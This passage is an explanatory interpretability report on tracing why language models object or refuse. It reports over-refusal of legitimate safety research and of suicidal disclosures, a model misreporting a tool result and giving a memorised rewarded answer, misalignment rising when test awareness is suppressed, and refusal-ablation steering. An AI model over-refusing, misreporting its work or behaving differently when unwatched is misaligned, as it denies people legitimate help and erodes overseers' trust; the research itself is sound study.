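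Arora's group compared these labels with a human expert's, using eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question. For inputs, the expert's labels scored 0.78 on average and the automatic ones 0.77. For effects on the output, the expert's labels scored 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. The comparison used the best of 20 automatic attempts for each group, and language models did the scoring, so it may overstate the quality of the automatic labels. Readers can still use the scores to identify labels to distrust. For example, the automatic description of inputs for the group that promotes "Austin" scored only 0.44.

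A high score means a label predicts well on the prompts used. If every prompt about a false record also contains the word "illegal", the labels "false record" and "illegal" might score about equally well. Distinguishing them requires some prompts that contain a false record or the word "illegal", but not both.

### Harmful advice and the word "ridiculous"

Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a case in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fails to warn a user. The user complains that the model gives "ridiculous" advice, says five pills are left over from breakfast, and can't remember which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Earlier researchers had written more than 150 variants of this message with similar meanings, and the rate of harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5% across them.

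For each variant, the team traced the model's prediction at the last position before the reply. They sorted the neurons from all the graphs into 20 groups. On the original message, they switched each group off or doubled its activations, sampling 50 replies each time. A language model judged whether each reply gave harmful advice. With no group changed, 28% of replies did.

| Group's automatic label | Word that activates it | Harmful advice, group off | Harmful advice, group doubled |
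|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | "pills" | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | "ridiculous" | 12% | 90% |

The user's complaint has no bearing on whether five pills are dangerous, so here a surface cue strongly affected whether the model protected the user. The "pills" group is harder to classify. Pills could do harm, but the danger lies in taking five at once, and the experiment doesn't show whether the group represents that. Across the variants, a stronger contribution from the "pills" group went with less harmful advice (a correlation of −0.70), and a stronger one from the "ridiculous" group went with more (0.71). With the "pills" group switched off, 21% of replies were incoherent, compared with 5% normally, so some of the effect of switching it off may come from general damage to the model.

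This experiment offers a way around the one-word limit. The team traced a single position but measured how each group of features affected complete replies. In the inspection record example, a researcher could trace the start of the reply for many versions of the employee's message, switch off one group of features at a time, and grade the full replies for whether they object and what reasons they give. This would connect features to the whole objection without a graph for every word.

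### What Anthropic has traced in Claude Opus 4.6

Developers have also begun to use attribution graphs on models they release. Anthropic lists them among the methods in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), alongside sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and describe their meaning in ordinary language. Anthropic built its graphs from a weakly causal crosscoder, a type of dictionary related to the CLT, and reports them for two behaviours.

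In one case, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a math problem, but the model wrote that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. The graph suggested a simpler cause. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active there. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the output through attention, and the earlier calculation had the stronger effect.

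The graph explained the number 491, but features for deception and mistakes became active only after the model had written it, when the activation oracle also described a deceptive response. Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted the number without meaning to deceive and then recognised its report as misleading. Similarly, the features active while the assistant explains the danger to tenants might appear only after "rather" and play no part in the decision to object.

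The other graph concerns a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, though the model had mistakenly been rewarded in training for answering 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 in its reasoning, wrote 48 anyway, and complained about it. The graph traced "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which supports Anthropic's view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The final answer did not come from the written reasoning. A model trained to object to requests of a certain form might likewise object even when it had found nothing wrong in its reasoning about the request.

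### Refusals to help with AI safety research

The card's closest example of a reasoned objection has no attribution graph. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had told Anthropic that earlier Claude models refused some of its research requests. Anthropic wrote a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 14% of them, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models.

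In one example, a user asks for code that makes test prompts more realistic, so that a model can't tell it's being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 objects in its reasoning that the task is deceptive, that someone could misuse the code, and that the code would undermine safety tests. The last reason is odd because the code is meant to improve the tests. Anthropic considered whether this reason might be a cover story but found no new features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave it.

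Features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour became active on the user's message, starting around the words about the model being unable to tell. Anthropic takes this activity, which preceded the reply, as evidence that the model refused because it genuinely perceived harm. It also suggests that such refusals happen because the model gives too much weight to wording common in attempts at misuse, such as justifying a request in advance or giving unnecessary background.

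Both explanations can be true, since suspicious wording could have made the request seem harmful. We can't tell from the active features whether they responded to the phrasing or to the plan to deceive a model under test. They show that a representation of harm was present, but not that the model used it in refusing. Anthropic reports no intervention on this refusal that would test this, although elsewhere in the card it suppresses the model's representations of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) again lists refusals of this kind as a case study, separately from its analyses of the model's internals.

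A graph could help here if a researcher chose the right token. The visible reply opens with "I need to decline", but the model had already decided to decline by the end of its reasoning, so a graph of the reply would add little. Earlier in the reasoning, the model writes that the request "raises serious concerns". A graph of "concerns" could show which features for harm contributed to that judgement and which parts of the user's message activated them.

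## When does an attribution graph give a wrong account?

A researcher who traces the right word, such as "concerns" in that refusal, can still reach a wrong answer. The graph may omit parts of the model's computation, and the parts it includes may differ from what the model does. These errors matter most when they favour one explanation of an objection over another. For example, the graph may omit a surface cue, or make an objection based on the facts look like a reaction to a word.

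### Traces that end in an error node

Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that searches for passwords, garbling the request with random capitals and scrambled letters. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

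The garbled text was very different from the CLT's training text, so the CLT probably reconstructed the model's activations poorly. An employee's hurried message, with typos and company abbreviations, might cause a milder version of the same problem. The graph would contain features for objecting but not show what activated them, so the researcher could not tell whether it was the facts or the wording.

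Errors also matter on ordinary text. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model that has not been fine-tuned as an assistant. Their method keeps 360 features active per token and learns during training how to divide them among the model's 36 layers. Over 100 prompts, it averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement score, the best of the four designs they compared. A JumpReLU design scored 0.897 and 0.589, despite using 452 active features per token.

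A replacement score of 0.617 means 38% of the influence on the output word came from error nodes rather than words in the prompt. The prompts resembled the CLT's training text, and the researchers kept only those where the model predicted the next word correctly, so the graph for an unusual request would probably score lower.

The errors were largest in the middle of the model. When every layer had the same number of active features, the CLT left more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 unexplained. Features that combine several facts, such as one for a false record, plausibly form in these layers. Doubling the number of features in the dictionary cut the unexplained variance by only about 11%, so halving it would take about six doublings if the trend continued.

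The joint replication by Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often block the important paths. For now, a researcher can report the share of error in every trace and treat a trace dominated by error as inconclusive.

### Why the model looked at a word

Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues show the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The likely reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time, and some attention heads match the current word to earlier copies and repeat what came next.

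In another example, the researchers asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with three years to choose from, and it answered "B" for 1945. The graph traced this answer to features on the tokens just after "(B)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to activate on the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. They suspect these features work by directing the model's attention to the right option, an effect the graph cannot represent. They write that in many such cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

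In the inspection record example, frozen attention could completely hide the influence of a surface cue. Suppose the company's instruction to push back makes attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to problems, including the missing inspection. The graph would show strong arrows from the missing inspection to the objection and perhaps none from the instruction. A researcher would conclude that the objection was based on substance, although the assistant might have overlooked the missing inspection without the instruction.

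Tracing attention means explaining an attention score, the number that determines how much one position draws on another. If *h*(from) is the activation vector at the position that is looking and *h*(to) is the vector at the position it looks at, the score for one attention head is

score = *h*(from)ᵀ *M* *h*(to)

where *M* is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. Writing each vector as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

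score ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *f*ⱼ (*d*ᵢᵀ *M* *d*ⱼ), summed over features *i* at the first position and *j* at the second

Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the attention. In the inspection example, a large term for "instruction to push back" paired with "no inspection" would reveal the hidden cue. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active features per token, as in Haiku's largest CLT, there can be about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, and several heads may contribute.

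A 2025 extension of attribution graphs accounts for attention, but nobody had reproduced it on an open model when the joint replication came out. Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B now list the pairs of features that influence attention, though that model is much smaller than a commercial assistant. Without such a tool, a researcher can at least inhibit the features for the instruction and let the attention patterns change, instead of holding them fixed as the usual experiments do.

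### Features that stayed silent

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on something having switched them off, as with the "can't answer" features in the question about Michael Jordan. A CLT has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues can add one to a graph only if they already suspect it matters. Besides comparing graphs for similar prompts, they suggest inhibiting the active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that switch on.

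Silent features matter most when the assistant fails to object. Suppose the employee adds that the legal department has approved the backdating, and the assistant fills in the form without comment. Features for permission may have suppressed the features for objecting, but a graph of the reply would show neither the suppressed features nor the connections that suppressed them. The CLT's global weights might reveal these connections. However, researchers often filter out spurious global weights by keeping only pairs of features that are active together, which also removes connections in which one feature consistently silences another.

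A graph may also lack a feature because the dictionary didn't learn it, even though the model represents the concept. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the others or the CLT had failed to learn the features. The same ambiguity would apply if the graph of the inspection objection contained no feature for a false record.

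### One concept split over many features

A CLT can also divide a concept more finely than a person would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature was active on only some of them. Features became more specific as the CLT grew. In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. A feature for US cities might not activate on New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent those two.

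Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 specific features for false records each add 0.1 to the objection and one feature for "illegal" adds 0.6. The false record contributes 1.2, twice as much as the word "illegal", but a ranking of single features puts "illegal" first, and pruning may remove most of the others. Splitting would then make an objection based on substance look like a reaction to a word. Absorption could do the same if the general feature for false documents fails to activate on inspection records.

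Combining related features into a supernode restores the total, but someone has to recognise all 12. Different features among them may also be active when the employee rewords her message, which makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is at work. Ameisen's group suggests using dictionaries that contain both general and specific features, like the nested dictionary tested on whole turns.

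Splitting can also break up quantities that vary smoothly. The joint replication cites other researchers' evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. These features can match the model's outputs on every prompt without preserving the structure the model uses. Likewise, an assistant might weigh how many people a false record would endanger but appear in a graph to react to a handful of fixed cases.

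### Labels and groups that a researcher chose

Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotting when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse mistakes with "dozens of gradations of refusal features". A similar check is impossible for objections, because nobody can list every request that a refusal feature might respond to.

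Ameisen's team leave out of their finished diagrams the parts of the graph that they consider necessary but boring, such as features that mark a prompt as a math problem, and they do not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining diagram explains. A diagram of an objection might therefore leave out a general tendency to push back, even though that tendency could be the main reason for the reply. Publishing the full graph lets other people check such omissions, and scoring labels on new prompts, as ADAG does, catches some wrong labels.

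### A multi-step computation rewritten as single steps

A CLT can also reproduce all of a network's outputs and still misrepresent how the network computes them. Researchers showed this in 2026 with a network whose workings they knew because they had set its weights by hand.

The network takes four inputs, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 1 or −1. It has to decide whether *w* differs from *x* and *y* also differs from *z*. Its first layer has four neurons:

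*p*₁ = ReLU(*w* − *x* − 1)  and  *p*₂ = ReLU(*x* − *w* − 1)

*p*₃ = ReLU(*y* − *z* − 1)  and  *p*₄ = ReLU(*z* − *y* − 1)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If *w* is 1 and *x* is −1, then *p*₁ = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two are equal, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0. So *p*₁ + *p*₂ is 1 exactly when the first pair differs, and *p*₃ + *p*₄ does the same for the second pair. The second layer combines them:

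*o* = ReLU(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and *o* is 1. Otherwise, *o* is 0. The network therefore takes two steps, and the second depends on the first.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Instead, first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and four others switched off the intermediate values when a pair was equal.

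A single feature can recognise a whole input because of its threshold. Suppose its input is *u* = *w* − *x* + *y* − *z* and its threshold is 3. When *w* = 1, *x* = −1, *y* = 1 and *z* = −1, *u* is 4 and the feature activates. Its decoder vector for the second layer can then write "yes" without any intermediate step. For every other input, *u* is at most 2 and the feature stays inactive. Three more features with different signs cover the other cases.

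A graph of this CLT would have arrows from the inputs to the answer but none from "the first pair differs" to the answer. This is wrong about the original network, which can no longer produce the answer when the link between its two layers is cut. Per-layer transcoders, whose features cannot write to later layers, recovered both steps.

This happens because CLTs are trained with a sparsity loss that penalizes every active feature, and nothing in the training loss rewards them for keeping the intermediate steps. On an input where the answer is yes, a faithful copy of the network needs three active features, two for the differing pairs and one for the answer, while the shortcut needs one. Writing to extra layers also adds relatively little penalty. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, so a feature with four equally long vectors is penalized about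 twice as much as a feature with one, while four separate features would be penalized four times as much.

A CLT could also replace the internal reasoning behind an objection with a shortcut. Suppose the assistant combines "nobody inspected the building" and "date it last March" into "false record", then combines that with "tenants rely on it" into a reason to object. A CLT might instead have an early feature that detects this combination of phrases and writes directly to the objection. The graph would run from the words of the request to "rather", with no node for a false record in between, so the assistant would appear to have learned to object to particular wording.

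### How far the rewrite goes in real language models

The same researchers looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, their CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in most later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had active features spread evenly across layers. In graphs of Gemma-2 2B for several dozen prompts, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

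They also compared the two kinds of graph for one sentence of the MIT License, a standard software licence, which Gemma-2 2B continues with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Inhibiting them made the model predict "selling" in the real licence and shifted its predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The CLT graph had no such features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

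This is weaker evidence than the toy network provides, because nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. The model may have memorised the licence, in which case the CLT's account would be right. But the interventions were on the original model, so the verb features influence the output, and a graph without them is at least incomplete.

Other results fit this account. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the early layers received more features than their difficulty would explain, with 13.8 active per token in layer 3, while the last layer received only 0.9. The researchers relate this to how easily features can write to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a missing step in their Copenhagen example. Per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not show this.

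One reader of the toy-model work objected that the CLT had only missed one feature in one case. The researchers replied that the loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network produce different outputs, since he cares about unfaithful graphs only when they lead to wrong predictions. For the invented shortcut above, one such input is *w* = 1.5, *x* = −1 and *y* = *z* = 1. The network's first layer gives 1.5 and its final output is 0.5, but the shortcut features are inactive because *u* is only 2.5. None of the 16 training inputs reveals this difference.

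The researchers proposed penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, but someone who had already tried this while training CLTs for a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how features spread across layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. For now, one safeguard is to trace the objection with both a per-layer transcoder and a CLT. If the per-layer graph contains a "false record" step and inhibiting it in the original model weakens the objection, the step matters even if the CLT graph omits it.

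### A circuit that carries steering may not produce the behaviour

Interventions can correct a misleading graph, but they can also mislead, because changing an internal state may control a reply through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested for this with refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open assistant model with 7 billion parameters.

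For each trait, they took a direction *v* that distinguishes activations with the trait from activations without it. The model's coordinate along that direction at a given token is

*z* = *v* · *h*

They then looked for two circuits. The reconstruction circuit comes before the direction and consists of the connections that bring *z* to its normal value. The transmission circuit comes after the direction and carries a change in *z* into the words of the reply. The nodes in both circuits are the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not transcoder features, so neither circuit shows which concepts are involved.

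To find a circuit, the researchers compared a clean run of the model with a corrupted one and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference. They then used two measures, where *m* is whatever the circuit is supposed to explain:

*F* = (*m*(circuit only) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted))

*N* = (*m*(clean) − *m*(circuit removed)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted))

Faithfulness, *F*, is the share of the difference that the circuit recovers by itself, and a circuit is called faithful if *F* is at least 85%. Necessity, *N*, is the share that disappears without the circuit. Both can exceed 100%.

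| Circuit | Connections | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy in the reply, reconstruction | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy in the reply, transmission | 2,998 | 91.6% | 99.7% |

For refusal, 699 of 260,956 possible connections were enough to rebuild the coordinate *z* on 64 harmful prompts that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. In the corrupted run, they had removed the refusal direction from every layer, so the circuit explains how *z* recovers from that removal. A harmful request may produce *z* in a different way.

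The researchers tested how much depends on *z* with a different set of connections, the 3,000 with the highest scores. Removing these lowered the model's log-odds of refusing, measured at the end of the prompt, from 4.94 to −9.73, while removing random sets of connections barely changed them. Restoring *z* to its normal value at layer 15, with the 3,000 connections still removed, raised the log-odds to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss. Almost all of these connections' effect on refusal therefore passed through *z*, a single number per token.

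Steering against refusal worked almost as well through the transmission circuit alone as through the whole model. Steering through the whole model cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers allowed the steering to act only through the circuit's 8,000 connections, the rate fell to 9.4%. When they allowed it to act only through a random set of connections, the rate stayed at 98.4%.

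The results for sycophancy were different. Steering lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and nearly all of this effect passed through 2,998 connections. But the largest reconstruction circuit tested for this direction, with 14,656 connections, did not reach 85% faithfulness. A direction measured on the prompt, before the reply, needed 16,451 connections to reach 85%.

The researchers also examined sycophancy that came from an instruction. They ran the model once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with the opposite instruction, then copied parts of the model's state from the second run into the first. Although the response direction had steered the model well, copying only the coordinate along it removed 29.7% of the difference in how much the model preferred the sycophantic answer. Copying everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and copying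 the complete state removed 80.8%.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu conclude that the circuits that transmit a steering intervention don't necessarily produce the behaviour. An objection may resemble sycophancy more than refusal here, because objections and sycophancy both involve how a model responds to what a user wants. Finding a direction that switches objections on and off would show that a researcher can control them, but not whether the facts, the word "illegal" or anything else led to the objection through that direction on the original prompt.

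### Interventions far stronger than natural activity

Strong interventions can widen this gap between what features can control and what they cause. Ameisen and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their original activations, and they often add inactive features at values well above those features' typical range. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature hardly affected the answer, and they saw an effect only at −5 times the original activation. They also typically try an intervention at several layers and use the layer where its effect is largest. The published effects are therefore closer to the largest effect a group of features can have than to its effect on an ordinary prompt.

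Researchers may need strong interventions because the features capture only part of a mechanism, but the graph predicts the effects of strong interventions less accurately than those of small ones. One layer after a disturbance, the responses of the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, the replacement model matched the direction of the original's response better than its size, and the errors in size were greatest for the largest dictionaries.

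A gentler test would take its replacement values from a real run of the model, as the sycophancy experiment did. For the inspection record, a researcher could set the features for "illegal" to the values they have on the same message without that word.

### What independent replications found

The method works outside Anthropic. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups built their own versions and obtained generally sensible graphs, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some of the components. In one case, researchers studied how Llama 3.2 1B reads "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. They found features that mark the end of a clause, and intervening on them changed how the model continued the sentence. Most replications use small models and simple tasks,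 so they offer little evidence about refusals and even less about objections.

A sharper test is whether a graph recovers a mechanism that researchers already know. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, traced the prompt, and measured which years each important feature promoted for every possible starting year.

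Many of the features were relevant, but the mechanism looked different. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. These two look more like entries in a table than parts of a comparison. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 in influence promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

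The feature labels were unreliable too. The passages that most strongly activated the top feature suggested that it responds to the later of several years, but its measured effects hardly depended on the starting year. Goodfire couldn't explain the mismatch and suggested that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. A researcher tracing an objection from a single message has the same problem and no known mechanism to compare the graph with. A feature labelled "falsified document" might have effects that its example passages don't suggest.

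### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two different circuits can explain the same behaviour about equally well. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built one circuit for refusal by joining a part before the refusal direction to a part after it, and another by searching directly from the prompt to the output. The joined circuit had 10,699 connections and a faithfulness of 85.6%, while the direct one had 21,605 connections and a faithfulness of 86.5%. Their method returns one high-scoring circuit per search and doesn't guarantee that it is the only one. They also cite work in which the circuit changes with the sample of prompts or their wording.

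Some of this variety comes from the method and some from the model. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, features specific to Jordan promote "basketball", and the word "sport" also triggers a general path that promotes the names of sports. The missing inspection and the word "illegal" could likewise both contribute to an objection, in which case neither is the only cause.

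Two circuits can both have high faithfulness scores, so the score can't settle which one the model uses. A researcher has to find a case where their predictions differ. If one circuit for the objection runs through "false record" and the other runs straight from "illegal", only the first predicts a change when the false-record features are set to the values they have on a message with a real inspection. Making that change in the original model can rule out at least one of the circuits.

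### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and describe them as a biased sample. Even in these cases, their account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph does give insight, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up experiments. If the same success rate held for objections, an auditor who traced 20 of them would understand about five, which could easily be the simplest.

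Lindsey's team hope such traces will eventually help auditors find deception or hidden goals, but they warn against exaggerating how ready the method is. They call the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model is safe. They think an audit might get lucky and catch a problem, as some of their case studies did, but they would give little weight to an audit that found nothing.

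## How can a trace separate the substance of a situation from surface cues?

A trace can attribute an objection to the missing inspection rather than to the word "illegal" only if the model represents the two separately. Nobody seems to have shown this for objections. For refusals, there is evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether they are about to refuse it.

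### Harm and refusal as separate representations

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the special tokens that follow the request and mark where the reply begins.

When the researchers left out the special tokens, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%, and the other two models also refused fewer. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form at these tokens, after the model has read the request.

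To find out what each position represents, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*(harmful)) − cos(*h*, *μ*(harmless))

Here *h* is the activation vector for the request, each *μ* is one of the averages, and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful ones.

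The models' mistakes are the most informative cases, because in them a request's harmfulness doesn't match the decision to refuse. At the end of the request, harmless questions that the models wrongly refused scored as harmless on average, and harmful requests that they wrongly answered scored as harmful. Just before the reply, the scores were reversed and matched what the models were about to do. The harmless questions came from *XSTest*, so they contained alarming words, which apparently led to refusals without making the models represent the questions as harmful.

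The difference between the two averages gives a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which they would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harm direction should push the model toward "Certainly" if it makes the model perceive more harm, while adding the refusal direction should push it toward "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

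Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Subtracting the harm direction from harmful requests changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

For the inspection record, a researcher could therefore trace the start of the reply and also measure the harm representation at the end of the employee's message. If the harm representation is weak and the assistant objects anyway, a surface cue or a general tendency to object probably influenced the reply directly. If it is strong, the cause is still unclear, because the word "illegal" could have strengthened the representation.

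The harm score is also imprecise and could easily misclassify a single request. Used as a classifier, it correctly identified all the harmless questions that Llama 2 had wrongly refused, 91.6% of those for Qwen 2, and only 78.5% for Llama 3. It recognised 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but fewer than 60% for each of the other two models.

### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

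A topic can also lead to a refusal when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Goel and colleagues tested how eight models reply to posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These people usually need a reply that acknowledges what they said and helps them reach human support, so refusing to engage can itself be unsafe.

The posts came from three datasets, with 1,504 from a Reddit support community, 1,500 from a collection labelled for self-harm and 243 from X. The researchers varied two additions to the prompt, a set of labels describing the signs of risk in the post and a protocol for replying that clinicians had helped to write. Each post appeared with neither addition, with one of them, or with both. A language model judged whether each reply refused and whether it contained any of 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of danger or giving inaccurate information. The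 judge was not told which model or prompt had produced the reply.

With neither addition, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% to 19%. These figures include replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and the other models rarely refused.

The labels reduced refusals without improving the replies. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. With both additions, faults fell in all 24.

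Goel and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. They measured it just before the reply, where models mainly represent refusal, according to Zhao and colleagues. They then tested whether each post's activations along this direction predicted outright refusal. The probability that a refused post scored higher than one the model engaged with was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama (0.5 would be chance). The other four models in this analysis refused too few posts for a thorough test.

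The researchers then removed the direction from the activations *h* at every layer:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

Here *d* is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. Where possible, half the posts in each sample were ones that the model had refused. Llama's refusals fell from 30–39% to below 1%. Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals fell from 20–31% to below 1%, although it still often referred people elsewhere or gave generic replies. Removing a random direction changed much less. Phi-4-mini's layer was chosen using data about these same refusals, but a layer chosen without such data gave largely the same results.

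Suppressing refusal made faulty replies more common in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with faults rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama. The replies also became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm. For Llama, the share that named it fell from 73.7% to 52.6%.

The researchers also tested how the clinicians' protocol reduced refusals. The protocol lowered activations along the refusal direction, so they added the average decrease back while keeping the protocol in the prompt. On the Reddit posts, Phi-4-mini's refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of its replies contained a fault, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. Most of the protocol's benefit therefore came from something other than lower refusal. In Llama, random shifts of the same size reduced refusals about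 as much, so the refusal direction explains less there.

These results show that a topic can activate the mechanism for refusing harmful requests. They don't establish that the models mistook the disclosures for harmful requests, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the mechanism didn't make the models respond to the person's situation. Similarly, if the assistant fills in the inspection record after a researcher suppresses its objection, that doesn't show that it now represents the record as honest.

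To see what shaped the content of poor replies, the researchers also drew attribution graphs for 20 replies in which three smaller models had overlooked signs of danger. For each reply, they chose up to ten distinctive words and traced each one, given all the text before it. The graphs for a reply can be merged because they share the same text, so a feature at a given position is the same node in each graph. Averaging each node's importance over the chosen words gives more weight to features that influence the whole reply. A language model then sorted the features into concepts that could be compared across replies.

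In Gemma-2 2B, concepts for distress and danger appeared together with hedging, which was present in five of the six replies. The Llama 3.2 1B graphs featured apologies and the style of online forums. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a generic supportive structure was only weakly connected to concepts for risk. The researchers call the graphs descriptive rather than causal. They traced the Qwen replies through a different model, and in 47 of the 165 graphs, the word they traced was not the tracing model's first choice.

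Goel and colleagues say that a direct test would compare graphs for matched replies, some that refuse and some that engage, and then intervene on the concepts that differ. A model's objection needs the same kind of test.

### Suspicion of a test

Surface cues can also include signs that a request is a test, not just particular words. Anthropic studied the effect of such signs in Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the model's representations of being tested. The researchers recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and took the difference to get a vector. They made four such vectors and subtracted each from the activations while the model worked through scenarios. As controls, they used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

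Inhibiting the vector that contrasted a simulated test conversation with an ordinary one had the clearest effect. Claude mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest increases were in cooperation with people trying to misuse it and with harmful system prompts. The other vectors had much smaller effects. In separate tests for blackmail, sabotage and flattery, the rates of bad behaviour stayed near zero for every vector.

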